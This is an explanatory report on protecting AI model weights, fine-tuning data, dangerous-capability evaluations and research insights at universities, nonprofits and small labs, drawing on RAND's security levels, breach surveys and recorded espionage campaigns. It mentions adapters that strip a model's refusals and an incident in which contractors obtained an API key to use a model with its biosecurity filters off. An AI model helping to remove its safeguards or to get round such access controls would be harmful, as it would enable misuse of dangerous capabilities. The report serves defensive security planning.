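# Securing model weights and sensitive AI research at universities, nonprofits and small labs

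## What is being protected, where it is held, and how security is graded

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. AI security has therefore focused mostly on protecting weights, and mostly at the few companies that train the largest models. But universities, nonprofits and small companies now also hold capable models, along with other material that can be nearly as sensitive. They have far less money for security and often have nobody whose job it is.

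Four composite examples, not real organisations, show the range of typical holders. The first is a university group made up of a professor and a dozen students and postdocs. They adapt existing models on a shared cluster, a pool of computers that the group does not run and that hundreds of people from other departments also use. The second is a 15-person nonprofit that works as an outside evaluator, testing developers' models independently of them. It trains no large models, but it writes tests and has logins to companies' unreleased models. The third is a start-up that trains its own models on rented cloud machines, and the weights make up most of the company's value. The fourth is a nonprofit institute that trains biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. It wants to publish nearly everything and is unsure about the rest.

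### What a thief could take

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is the source of the security scale now in wide use. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Besides the weights and the means to run them, the thief needs only the model's architecture, and may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can also remove the developer's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights. The developer cannot take the model back. By 2024, RAND counted one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

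None of this applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of such a model, so the university group does not need to hide the model it started from, though it may need to protect what it adds.

Often the addition is an adapter, a small file of extra weights produced by fine-tuning that changes a larger model's behaviour. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, while its adapter may take up only a hundred megabytes. If the larger model is public, a thief needs to steal only the adapter. An adapter that adds virology knowledge to a public model, or stops it refusing requests, contains everything that makes the modified version more worrying than the harmless original.

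An adapter is trained on fine-tuning data, which consists of examples used to train an existing model further, for instance to add knowledge or remove refusals. A thief who has the data can repeat the fine-tuning on a newer, better model, so the data may stay useful after the adapter is obsolete. Data that contains expert answers to questions about pathogens is also hazardous to read.

The same goes for a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The marking scheme may contain the answers the test checks for. If the test leaks, a developer can also train on it, deliberately or by accident, and later scores then mean little.

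Evaluators and researchers sometimes also work with a reduced-safeguard model, a version made for testing or research that refuses less than the public one. Someone who wants a few answers from such a model needs only access to it, not its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 incident at Anthropic in which a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was among Anthropic's most capable and was running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The path stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was accessible for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April and contained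 it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights.

Unpublished research insights are the least tangible of these materials. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model to use immediately, a stolen insight cannot be run, but a thief with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers can apply it to every model they train afterwards. The paper's example is training a model on human judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned of this technique before publication would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models.

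### RAND's scale for weights

RAND based its 2024 framework on the literature and interviews with 32 experts. The framework begins with 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, tampered supplies and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public.

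The experts then scored how feasible each vector was, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for five classes of attacker. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic protections. The security levels follow from these scores. A measure against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose corresponding attacker scored above 1 on that vector. RAND adjusted the result over several rounds of comment. The levels are therefore organised expert judgement, and RAND offers them as a rough guide, not a compliance standard.

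| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources for one operation | Main requirements, on top of the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some security training, several days, up to $1,000 | Access control and logs, multifactor login, regular updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, a register of copies, hardware security keys, outside reviews, rapid incident response |
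| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with few resources but real access | Few people with access, narrow software interfaces to the weights, sign-off by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Isolated storage, hardware limits on data leaving, confidential computing, four independent layers |
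| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage cut off from all networks, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing, in the fourth row, means hardware that keeps data encrypted in use and can prove which software is running.

Much of SL1 is built into modern devices and cloud services, and RAND considers it sufficient against only the most trivial attackers. SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary security measures everywhere, without gaps. Its threat model leaves out insiders, even though RAND names them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, the defender has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access, and at SL4 the critical protections move from software into hardware.

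RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach in 2024. The references in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) give some idea of how demanding SL5 is. They include the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence and a National Security Agency specification for radio-shielded enclosures.

Strong security in one category does not make up for weak security in another. Locking the data centre does not protect against a bribed engineer, and protecting one copy of the weights well may not help if a second copy is less secure.

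SL1 and SL2 deserve a good deal of trust because the experts largely agreed on them, and they are also the levels that an organisation with a small budget can afford. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disputed whether the number of people with access to weights must fall to the low tens.

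### Insights, and why they are harder to contain

In July 2026, RAND extended the scale from weights to insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most come from the 2024 list, but six are new, including former employees, people who coax a researcher into talking, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder.

Weights can be kept in a file on one guarded server, but a training method exists at once in code, a design document, a chat thread and the heads of those who worked on it, and each of these needs a different defence. An important idea can also be compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call, as participants at RAND's workshop said of the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind most language models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between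 how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

The experts also rated several attack vectors as feasible even for amateurs: exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former staff, tricking employees, and tampered open-source software. These attacks succeed mainly because of defenders' lapses, which puts organisations without security staff at a disadvantage, but the remedies are cheap.

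The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same five classes of attacker and sit on top of the levels for weights:

- ISL1 adds little to SL1, chiefly monitoring of important devices and networks.
- ISL2 brings in an informal need-to-know rule, so that sensitive work goes only to the teams that need it, along with proper exit procedures for people who leave.
- ISL3 requires formal classification of documents, separate compartments with their own access lists, a ban on personal devices for AI research, and monitoring of staff behaviour.
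- ISL4 adds networks with no outside connection, shielded rooms, strict travel policies and a duty to report relationships.
- ISL5 ends remote work on insights, restricts some of them to staff with security clearance, and may involve living quarters on site.

An organisation can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. It could protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2, for example, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

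The university group probably can't go beyond ISL2 without becoming a different kind of group. Its members talk to visitors, present unfinished work and intend to publish. Most of its insights need protection only for the months before a paper appears, if at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights an organisation should share.

### Where the large developers stand

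The top of the scale is a poor standard for a small organisation because the richest companies in the field do not reach it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, found that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment.

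There are few estimates of the security levels labs have actually reached, and they are rough. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a more recent grade from a December 2026 *Financial Times* story, in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise grade but a weaker one to the general finding, because Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report had excluded sophisticated insiders,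 and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

Attackers far weaker than a state have also broken into an AI company. In September 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, hacked OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

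Money is only part of the explanation. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that better security would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting what employees can see, which could slow model development. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that threats from states exceed what any company can address alone.

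A small organisation that fully met SL2 would be at roughly the level where Thiergart placed most leading labs in 2025. Whether that is enough depends on who would want the material. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets SL2 for models that give a first degree of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, on the ground that the groups who would gain most from such help are unlikely to be capable of an SL3-grade theft. It recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, with the requirement that the whole field adopt it. One weakness in the argument about weapons is that a more capable thief might sell or publish what it took. A small organisation can still follow the framework in first considering who might steal its material, which costs nothing.

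### Where the scale fits badly

RAND wrote its framework for frontier companies. Of the 32 people interviewed, 14 worked at such companies and four had worked at one before. The others came from national security agencies, the security industry and insider-threat work. None of these groups represented universities or small nonprofits, and the framework's assumptions reflect their absence.

RAND assumes that model weights take up a terabyte or more, a size that makes theft easier to notice and prevent. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by 100 days, but it would delay the theft of a 16-gigabyte model by less than two days and that of a 100-megabyte adapter by about 15 minutes.

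RAND's report also covers only large language models and similar systems, and it leaves out training data and source code. Many of its measures would work just as well for the biology institute, but RAND didn't set its security levels with biological models in mind, and they don't cover the institute's curated data.

The staffing requirements are also hard to meet. SL2 calls for qualified security personnel to be constantly available. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time people, which is more than a quarter of the evaluator's workforce. An outside firm on call would be the realistic substitute. At SL4, RAND calls for a security team with experience of intelligence agencies, but large labs now hire from those agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*), and the start-up will not outbid them.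 Even the SL3 rule that several people must approve sensitive access gives little protection in a company where the same two engineers administer everything.

RAND also addresses organisations that can carry out the measures themselves, which the university group cannot do. The group does not decide when the cluster's software is updated, who else has an account or how long logs are kept, so the cluster could remain at SL1 even if the group's own conduct were faultless.

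The evaluator is the most unusual case because it may hold no weights. RAND considers five environments: training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and installation at another organisation's site. None of these covers a folder of test questions or a key to another organisation's unreleased model. The parts of the framework the evaluator can use are the description of attackers and the basic account protections in SL1 and SL2, because a thief would target its passwords and keys.

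## What breach statistics show about universities, nonprofits and small firms

RAND's levels describe what different attackers can do, but not how often anyone attacks a university or a small nonprofit. Evidence on how often this happens comes from surveys and collections of breach reports that cover whole sectors of the economy. None of them has a category for organisations that hold AI models, so the figures are useful only if the reader keeps in mind what each one counts.

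### British universities

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office survey organisations every year about attacks on their computers. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) gives the latest results for businesses and charities. For its education annex, DSIT surveyed 49 higher education institutions by telephone between August and December 2025, along with schools and further education colleges. Because the sample included so few universities, the margin of error is as high as 11.9 percentage points.

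All but one of the 49 (98%) had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 43% of businesses. For 29% it happened at least weekly, though given the margin of error the true share could be from about 18% to 40%.

The survey counts any breach or attack that the organisation noticed, including phishing, which means fraudulent messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Most of these events were not breaches in the strict sense of data being confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. Among the colleges and universities that noticed any attack, 96% had noticed phishing. One university told interviewers that it would not matter if 3,000 such emails came in, as long as its systems blocked them. The 98% figure therefore mainly shows that universities receive phishing emails.

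The breakdown by type of attack is more informative. DSIT combines further and higher education here, and of the 77 institutions that had identified an attack, 29% reported unauthorised access to files or networks by staff, 23% by students and 17% by outsiders. Among businesses that had identified an attack, 2% reported such access by staff and 2% by outsiders. The survey does not distinguish staff who opened a colleague's folder out of curiosity from those who stole something, and the education percentages represent only about 22, 18 and 13 institutions. Even so, they matter for anyone planning to stop at SL2, which does not cover insiders, and especially for the university group on its shared cluster.

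### Attacked more, or better at noticing

Universities also have stronger formal defences than most businesses. DSIT found that 45% of them had acted on all of the "10 Steps to Cyber Security", a set of government guidelines, compared with 3% of businesses. Almost all (96%) used security monitoring tools. All had taken steps to identify risks in the past year, compared with 52% of businesses. Organisations that look harder for breaches find more of them, so better detection probably explains part of the gap between 98% and 43%.

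Size probably explains another part of the difference. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, and the survey counts an organisation as affected if a single event occurs anywhere in it. If each employee has a 0.5% chance per year of being involved in an attack that someone notices, a firm of ten people has about a 5% chance of at least one such event, while a university with 5,000 staff is practically certain to have one, even though the rate per person is the same. The same effect appears in the survey, where 42% of the smallest businesses and 69% of large ones had identified an attack.

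Large businesses are therefore the better comparison, and 30% of them had covered all 10 Steps. Universities are still more likely to report an attack (98%, compared with 69% of large businesses). They also report more denial-of-service and ransomware attacks, which are hard to overlook. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network until it stops working, and attackers use ransomware to lock an organisation's files and demand money. Among colleges and universities that had identified an attack, 49% had experienced denial of service and 14% ransomware, compared with 6% and 3% of businesses. The business figures include very small firms, which exaggerates the difference. Universities probably do face more attacks, but by a much smaller factor than a comparison with all businesses suggests.

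The formal controls may also be a poor guide to how well a research group's computers are protected. The survey's respondents answered for the whole institution, so a university can truthfully report that it monitors its systems even if nobody monitors one department's cluster. Of the universities surveyed, 49% held personal data without protection such as encryption or anonymisation, compared with 14% of businesses. One university's IT specialist told interviewers, "My team has gone down from five to one", and said nobody was available to install updates proactively. Another university closed about 150,000 alumni accounts that had been idle for years, after attackers had used alumni accounts in a couple of attacks.

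### Charities and small companies

In DSIT's survey, 28% of charities had identified a breach or attack, a lower share than among businesses. This doesn't show that charities are safer, because their weaker defences and declining attention to security probably lead them to miss more incidents. Only 38% of charities required two-factor login, against 47% of businesses, and only 45% had network firewalls, against 74%. The share of charities whose senior managers treated cyber security as a high priority had fallen from 68% to 60% in a year.

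The average charity is also a poor match for an AI nonprofit, since many charities are small local groups with few computers and little worth stealing. Among high-income charities, 34% had been the victim of a cyber crime, a narrower category than a breach or attack, compared with 10% of low-income charities. The 15-person evaluator and the biology institute are probably more like the high-income charities, or like information and communication businesses, 63% of which had identified a breach or attack.

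The median cost that organisations estimated for their most disruptive breach or attack was £0 for both businesses and charities, and even the 95th percentile was only £4,000 for businesses and £1,000 for charities. These figures are reassuring about phishing but not about stolen AI material, because a thief who copies an adapter leaves the original in place, and any misuse of the copy harms other people.

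### Espionage in Verizon's data

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is a better source on who the attackers are. Verizon, an American telecoms company, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The report covers November 2024 to October 2025 and shows how many of its incidents were breaches in the strict sense.

Verizon recorded 1,302 incidents in education, of which 1,252 were breaches. Many contributors to its data get involved only after something has gone wrong, so this does not mean that 96% of attacks succeed. Money was a motive in 78% of the breaches and espionage in 21%. Across all sectors, espionage was a motive in 13%.

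People inside the organisation played a part in 22% of education breaches. According to Verizon's full report, internal cases are often mistakes or shortcuts that backfire, so these people were not necessarily spies or thieves. Errors such as sending data to the wrong person figured in 17% of education breaches.

Whether the espionage figure applies to an AI organisation depends on its industry classification. Verizon sorts victims by the first two digits of their code in the North American Industry Classification System. The system classifies organisations by their main activity, so it has no nonprofit sector. A nonprofit that mainly does scientific research belongs in sector 54, with consultancies and law firms. One that mainly campaigns or gives grants belongs in sector 81, with churches and repair shops. An AI start-up falls under sector 51 if it mainly publishes software, and under sector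 54 if it mainly does research or writes custom software for clients.

| Verizon's category | AI-related organisations it would include | Breaches | Share with an espionage motive | Share known to be at small organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education (61) | University research groups | 1,252 | 21% | 17% |
| Professional (54) | Research nonprofits, research start-ups, custom software firms | 2,558 | 5% | 54% |
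| Information (51) | Start-ups that publish software | 1,099 | 16% | 18% |
| Other services (81) | Advocacy groups, grant-making foundations | 885 | 23% | 23% |
| Finance (52) | None of the four examples | 1,300 | 3% | 28% |
| Healthcare (62) | None of the four examples | 1,438 | 2% | 32% |
| Small organisations, all sectors | Any with fewer than 1,000 employees | 7,152 | None | All |

The evaluator and the biology institute most likely belong in sector 54, where espionage accounts for 5% of breaches. If they did the same work but spent more time on advocacy, the figure would be 23%. The start-up's figure could be 16% or 5%, depending on how it earns its money. A foreign intelligence service would hardly care about these differences in work and revenue, so none of these percentages is a good basis for a security budget.

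The figure for small organisations is even less reliable. Verizon recorded no espionage and no internal actors in 7,152 breaches at these organisations. The absence of internal actors is implausible, because it would mean that no employee had caused a breach by emailing a file to the wrong person. A more likely explanation is that contributors tend to record the victim's size in ransomware cases and leave it out in others. Verizon did not know the victim's size in about two thirds of all breaches, or in 1,014 of the 1,252 in education. About 96% of the ransomware victims whose size it did know were small.

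This also casts doubt on the low figure for sector 54, because more than half of its breaches come from the group that shows no espionage. Without those breaches, the espionage share would be about 11%, assuming that contributors record motives equally often for small organisations and others.

A sector's espionage figure also depends partly on where its known victims are. Espionage accounts for 3% of breaches in North America, 27% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 36% in Asia and the Pacific. Verizon attributes part of the high Asia-Pacific figure to which organisations send it data from the region. The percentages for motives exclude breaches with an unknown motive, so one cannot take 21% of 1,252 and conclude that spies broke into about 260 schools and universities.

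The figure for universities alone is probably higher than 21%, because Verizon's education sector includes primary and secondary schools, which have little that a foreign intelligence service would want. Any count of discovered breaches will also tend to understate espionage, because spies try to stay unnoticed while ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid.

### Which sectors states attack

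Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* summarises the 2025 edition of the company's annual report, which draws on what Microsoft sees on its customers' systems and covers July 2024 to June 2025. It describes a notable expansion of state-sponsored activity against communications, research and academia, and finds that Chinese state-affiliated groups increasingly attack non-governmental organisations (NGOs). But attacks purely for espionage made up only 4% of incidents, while extortion and ransomware made up at least 52%.

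The 2025 edition also placed research and academia among the three most affected sectors, along with government and IT. Microsoft's ranking includes criminal attacks as well as state ones, so it doesn't show which sectors states target most.

Government agencies were the top target of Russian state hackers, followed by research and education, then NGOs and think tanks, according to Microsoft data reported in Moldova Live's *Microsoft: Russian Cyberattacks in 2025 Targeted Ukraine and NATO States*. The trade blog Practical 365 lists NGOs among the main targets of Chinese state groups, alongside IT firms, telecoms providers, government agencies and the military.

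This is easy to overstate. Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) describes the expansion into research and academia as "mostly within expected scope and volume", aimed largely at the usual targets of intelligence work. Microsoft also sees only what happens around its own products, and it sells security. The rankings are a year old, and readers can check the current order in the new edition, which Cox (2026) introduced in October 2026 in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*.

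Microsoft reports that Russian groups have attacked small businesses in countries that support Ukraine, and suggests that the groups may see these firms as a way into larger organisations that takes fewer resources than attacking them directly. Attackers could use an evaluator with logins to several developers' unreleased models in the same way, even if it has nothing worth stealing on its own machines.

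The state-linked threat most likely to reach the start-up may be a job applicant. North Korean IT workers use stolen identities to get remote programming jobs abroad. Verizon estimates that they have used about 15,000 identities, at three to five per worker, which would mean roughly 3,000 to 5,000 workers. Other researchers have found them moving into AI jobs. Most seem to want the salary. Some have suggested that they also help state hackers get in, but Verizon could not find enough data to confirm this. Still, a remote engineer hired under a false name could have legitimate access to weights from the first week, and breach counts would not include the case until someone noticed it.

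### How attackers get in, and why they succeed

The sources disagree about how attackers usually get in. In Verizon's education data, 34% of breaches began with an exploited software vulnerability, 22% with phishing and 8% with stolen credentials. *The State of Ransomware in Education 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of ransomware victims, including 95 higher education institutions, that the security vendor Sophos commissioned. Among those institutions, malicious email was the cause in 29% of cases, compromised credentials in 27%, phishing in 23% and exploited vulnerabilities in only 13%, down from 35% a year earlier.

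Verizon's data includes schools and every type of breach, and much of it comes from investigators, while Sophos asked victims of one type of attack what they believed had happened. A single campaign can shift a year's figures. In late summer 2025, a ransomware gang compromised more than 100 organisations, many of them in education, through a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of administrative software.

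Neither source shows the full effect of the AI models released in 2026, because Verizon's data end in October 2025 and Sophos finished its survey in March 2026. Sophos expects exploitation to rise again as AI finds vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. Verizon found that organisations were already getting slower, with the median time to fix a vulnerability known to be under attack rising from 32 to 43 days. Given the disagreement, a small organisation would be unwise to neglect either software updates or account protection.

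When Sophos asked victims why the attack had succeeded, 53% of the higher education institutions said they had lacked the skills or knowledge to detect and stop it in time, compared with 35% of victims across all sectors. Sophos sells security services, so it has an interest in finding a shortage of expertise. But the 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance with 95 respondents, and it fits the British account of a security team cut from five people to one.

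In 65% of the survey's education cases, schools included, the victim's firewall had identified the attack before the ransomware ran, yet the attackers still encrypted data in about half of those cases. A warning is of little use if nobody is available to act on it. The respondents came from organisations with at least 100 employees, so the survey doesn't cover groups as small as the evaluator, which may have nobody to read the warnings.

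In the survey, 98% of education victims whose attack began with compromised credentials had some form of multifactor login. This does not show that multifactor login fails, because the survey included only victims and left out institutions where it had stopped the attack. Microsoft estimates that phishing-resistant multifactor login stops over 99% of attacks on accounts, though nearly all of those attacks are simple attempts to guess passwords.

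### What the counts leave out

Counts of the people affected are even less useful here. The *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US nonprofit, draws on the notices that breached organisations file with American state agencies and the federal health department. It lists 1,969 separate breaches in the first half of 2026, including 90 in education and 89 at nonprofits. Education accounted for under 5% of the breaches but 81% of the people affected, or 279.5 million out of 343 million.

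Nearly all the people affected by education breaches were affected by one attack. In April 2026 intruders broke into Canvas, Instructure's course platform, which thousands of schools and universities use. They took usernames, email addresses, enrolment details and messages. A filing in Wisconsin put the number of affected users at 275 million. Without that breach, education accounts for about 4.5 million of the remaining 68 million people, or under 7%.

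The figure of 275 million is the attackers' claim, and nobody has verified it. Instructure says Canvas has more than 30 million users, and the public filings confirm only about 18,400 people. The company paid the attackers to return and destroy the data under what it called an "agreement".

The universities that used Canvas lost data although nobody had broken into their own systems. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 40% of education breaches, and Microsoft (2026) describes attackers moving through the trusted links between organisations, their suppliers and their cloud platforms. A start-up on rented cloud machines and a university group on a shared cluster both depend on systems that somebody else has to secure.

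None of these datasets counts stolen model weights. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collects notices of breaches involving personal information. An adapter or a set of test questions about pathogens would normally contain none, so its theft alone would not require a notice. DSIT reports how attackers got in and what they disrupted, but not which research files they copied. Verizon records the type of data taken, and lists "secrets" in 19% of education breaches, compared with 13% of breaches overall. Stolen models might be recorded under "secrets", "internal" or "other", but the published figures don't show whether they are.

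## Recorded espionage campaigns against academic research

Stolen model weights do not appear in the breach counts, and a general news search in December 2026 found no confirmed theft of weights from a university or nonprofit. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the security companies that uncover spying rarely name the victims or list the stolen files.

The recorded campaigns targeted things other than model weights, such as emails, passwords and engineering software. They still show how state-linked attackers approach researchers, which can't be learned from Verizon's 21% espionage share for education. Most of the evidence points to China, whose government denies carrying out cyberespionage.

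### A medical university, September 2023 to November 2025

In June 2026 Google disclosed a long campaign by a group it calls UNC6508 and links to China. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes victims across the United States and Canada, including hospitals, universities, military health institutions, professional associations and health regulators. The group consistently targeted servers running REDCap, a web platform that medical researchers use to build surveys and databases.

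Google gives a full account of only one victim, a medical research university. The group broke into its REDCap server in September 2023 and three months later installed malware that recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in. Whenever the university upgraded REDCap, the malware copied itself into the new version, and it went unnoticed for more than a year. Some of the recorded login details also worked for an administrator account on the university's wider systems. The group used that account to create a mail rule that silently sent a copy of every matching email to a Gmail address. Organisations normally use such rules to check messages for prohibited content. Google saw activity until November 2025.

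The rule contained nearly 150 keywords and search terms, according to Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026). The group was looking for information on AI, drones, cyber warfare, military strategy in the Indo-Pacific and medical research. The list also included specific people's phone numbers and email addresses. Spelling mistakes suggest somebody maintained it by hand. One term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in the Chinese province of Guangdong from July 2025. If the outbreak prompted that entry, the group was still updating its list almost two years after it first got in.

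Google does not say how many emails the group received or whether any concerned AI. Forwarded email would be a good way to collect unpublished insights, test questions, API keys and links to shared folders, but not to steal a model, since most mail systems reject an attachment as large as a 100-megabyte adapter. The group may also have taken stored files, because Whitsell and colleagues list searching them among its techniques.

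The group most likely first entered the server through an outdated version of REDCap, but Google could not confirm this. REDCap lets administrators keep old versions running alongside the current one, and Google saw the group probing several organisations for old versions with known flaws. REDCap issued critical security fixes in 2023, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The later steps are clearer, and ordinary measures would have interrupted them. If the administrator account had had a separate password, the recorded passwords would not have worked on it. A second login step, preferably a hardware key, would probably have stopped the group even with the right password. Regular checks of the mail rules could have exposed the forwarding, which began more than a year after the break-in and so ran for at most about 14 months.

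Upgrading REDCap did not remove malware already on the server, so an infected server also needs a scan or a clean rebuild. Blocking logins from abroad would not have helped, because the group logged in to the administrator account from American internet addresses.

Tracking the attackers did not immediately reveal all their victims. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* reports that Google had tracked the group since early 2025, yet the activity at the university continued until that November. Of the four example organisations, the biology institute most resembles the victims, and it may well run REDCap itself.

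### Mail servers in physics and engineering departments

In July 2026, Proofpoint, an American email security company, disclosed another campaign that was still under way. Its report, *One Email Closer to the Edge*, describes attacks since May on the mail servers of physics and engineering departments at major US and Canadian universities. Proofpoint calls the group behind them UNK_MassTraction and considers it probably China-aligned, partly because some of the group's emails came through a covert network that several Chinese groups seem to share.

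The servers ran Roundcube, an open-source webmail program, in versions with publicly known security flaws. The group used two of these flaws, whose catalogue numbers date from 2024 and 2025, so the departments probably had many months to install the fixes. The emails looked like dull marketing messages. Opening one in Roundcube, without clicking on anything, set off an attack that stole passwords and two-factor login material and then tried to take lasting control of the server. Updating Roundcube would have prevented this, unlike training staff to avoid suspicious links.

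The recipients were mostly administrators and professors, in departments with national security ties or in astrophysics and particle physics. Proofpoint thinks it may not have mattered who received the emails, since opening one was enough to compromise the whole server. It also believes the group checked beforehand which departments ran vulnerable versions and chose its targets accordingly. A department could become a target partly because of its neglected software, regardless of how valuable its research was. The university group on its shared cluster doesn't run a mail server, but it could be exposed in the same way if a former student set up a wiki or file server that nobody has updated since.

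Proofpoint had identified fewer than ten victims and estimated that the campaign had affected a few dozen universities, according to CyberScoop's *Suspected Chinese espionage group used a Roundcube exploit chain*. Greg Lesnewich, a Proofpoint researcher, thought it very likely that many victims did not yet know they had been compromised. CyberScoop writes that the attackers broke in to steal sensitive data, but Lesnewich said Proofpoint had no data on what they stole because it sees only the incoming emails. Nobody has shown that the attackers were looking for AI research.

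### Academics as a route to AI companies

An older campaign raises the possibility that attackers use academics to reach companies. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* describes emails from May 2024 that targeted American organisations involved in AI, "including those in academia, private industry, and government service". The emails mentioned an AI tool and asked to be put in touch with technical staff. An attached file installed SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

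The emails went to fewer than ten people across these sectors, all of whom appeared to be directly connected to a single leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint thought the sender probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. It found signs of Chinese-speaking operators but could not link the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence.

Proofpoint does not name the organisation, explain the connections or say whether any of the attacks worked. An academic might be connected to the organisation through a part-time job, a joint paper or a contract to test its models. The attackers may have looked for people who knew the organisation's secrets but were not protected by its security. They may equally have collected the names of everyone they could link to it, since almost all the addresses targeted in SugarGh0st campaigns appeared to be public.

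Such a small campaign isn't enough to show that academics are a usual route into AI companies, but it suggests that a researcher's connections can matter more to an attacker than their employer. That makes the evaluator, which has logins to several companies, the most exposed of the four examples. A professor who works part-time at an AI company is in a similar position. They can reduce the risk by keeping the company's material only on its own accounts and machines, so that someone who breaks into the university's systems won't find it there.

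A more recent campaign targeted people who work on AI policy. In July 2026 TA419, a China-aligned group, impersonated prominent economists and AI experts to steal passwords, according to Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026). DiMolfetta's *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (2026) reports that the group also posed as an Anthropic employee. The emails typically proposed a joint project, then led the target to a website that collected passwords.

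AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) names Alex Engler, head of the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, as one of the targets. Engler received an invitation that appeared to come from Lynne Parker, a former White House science official. The invitation "felt slightly, nebulously off", and Engler realised the sender was an impostor after checking with others in the field.

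This campaign also involved fewer than ten people. Proofpoint concluded that the group was interested in American policymaking as well as in stealing technology. A foreign intelligence service could therefore target a nonprofit that advises governments on AI, even if the nonprofit holds no models or dangerous data.

### Requests that needed no break-in

Some researchers have sent sensitive software to an impostor who asked for it. US prosecutors accuse Song Wu, an engineer at the Chinese state-owned aerospace company AVIC, of posing by email as American researchers and engineers and asking their colleagues for programs and source code. The software was for aerospace engineering and could be used to design missiles. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia says in *Chinese National Charged for Multi-Year “Spear-Phishing” Campaign* that the targets worked at NASA, the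 armed forces, the Federal Aviation Administration, private companies and major research universities in six states.

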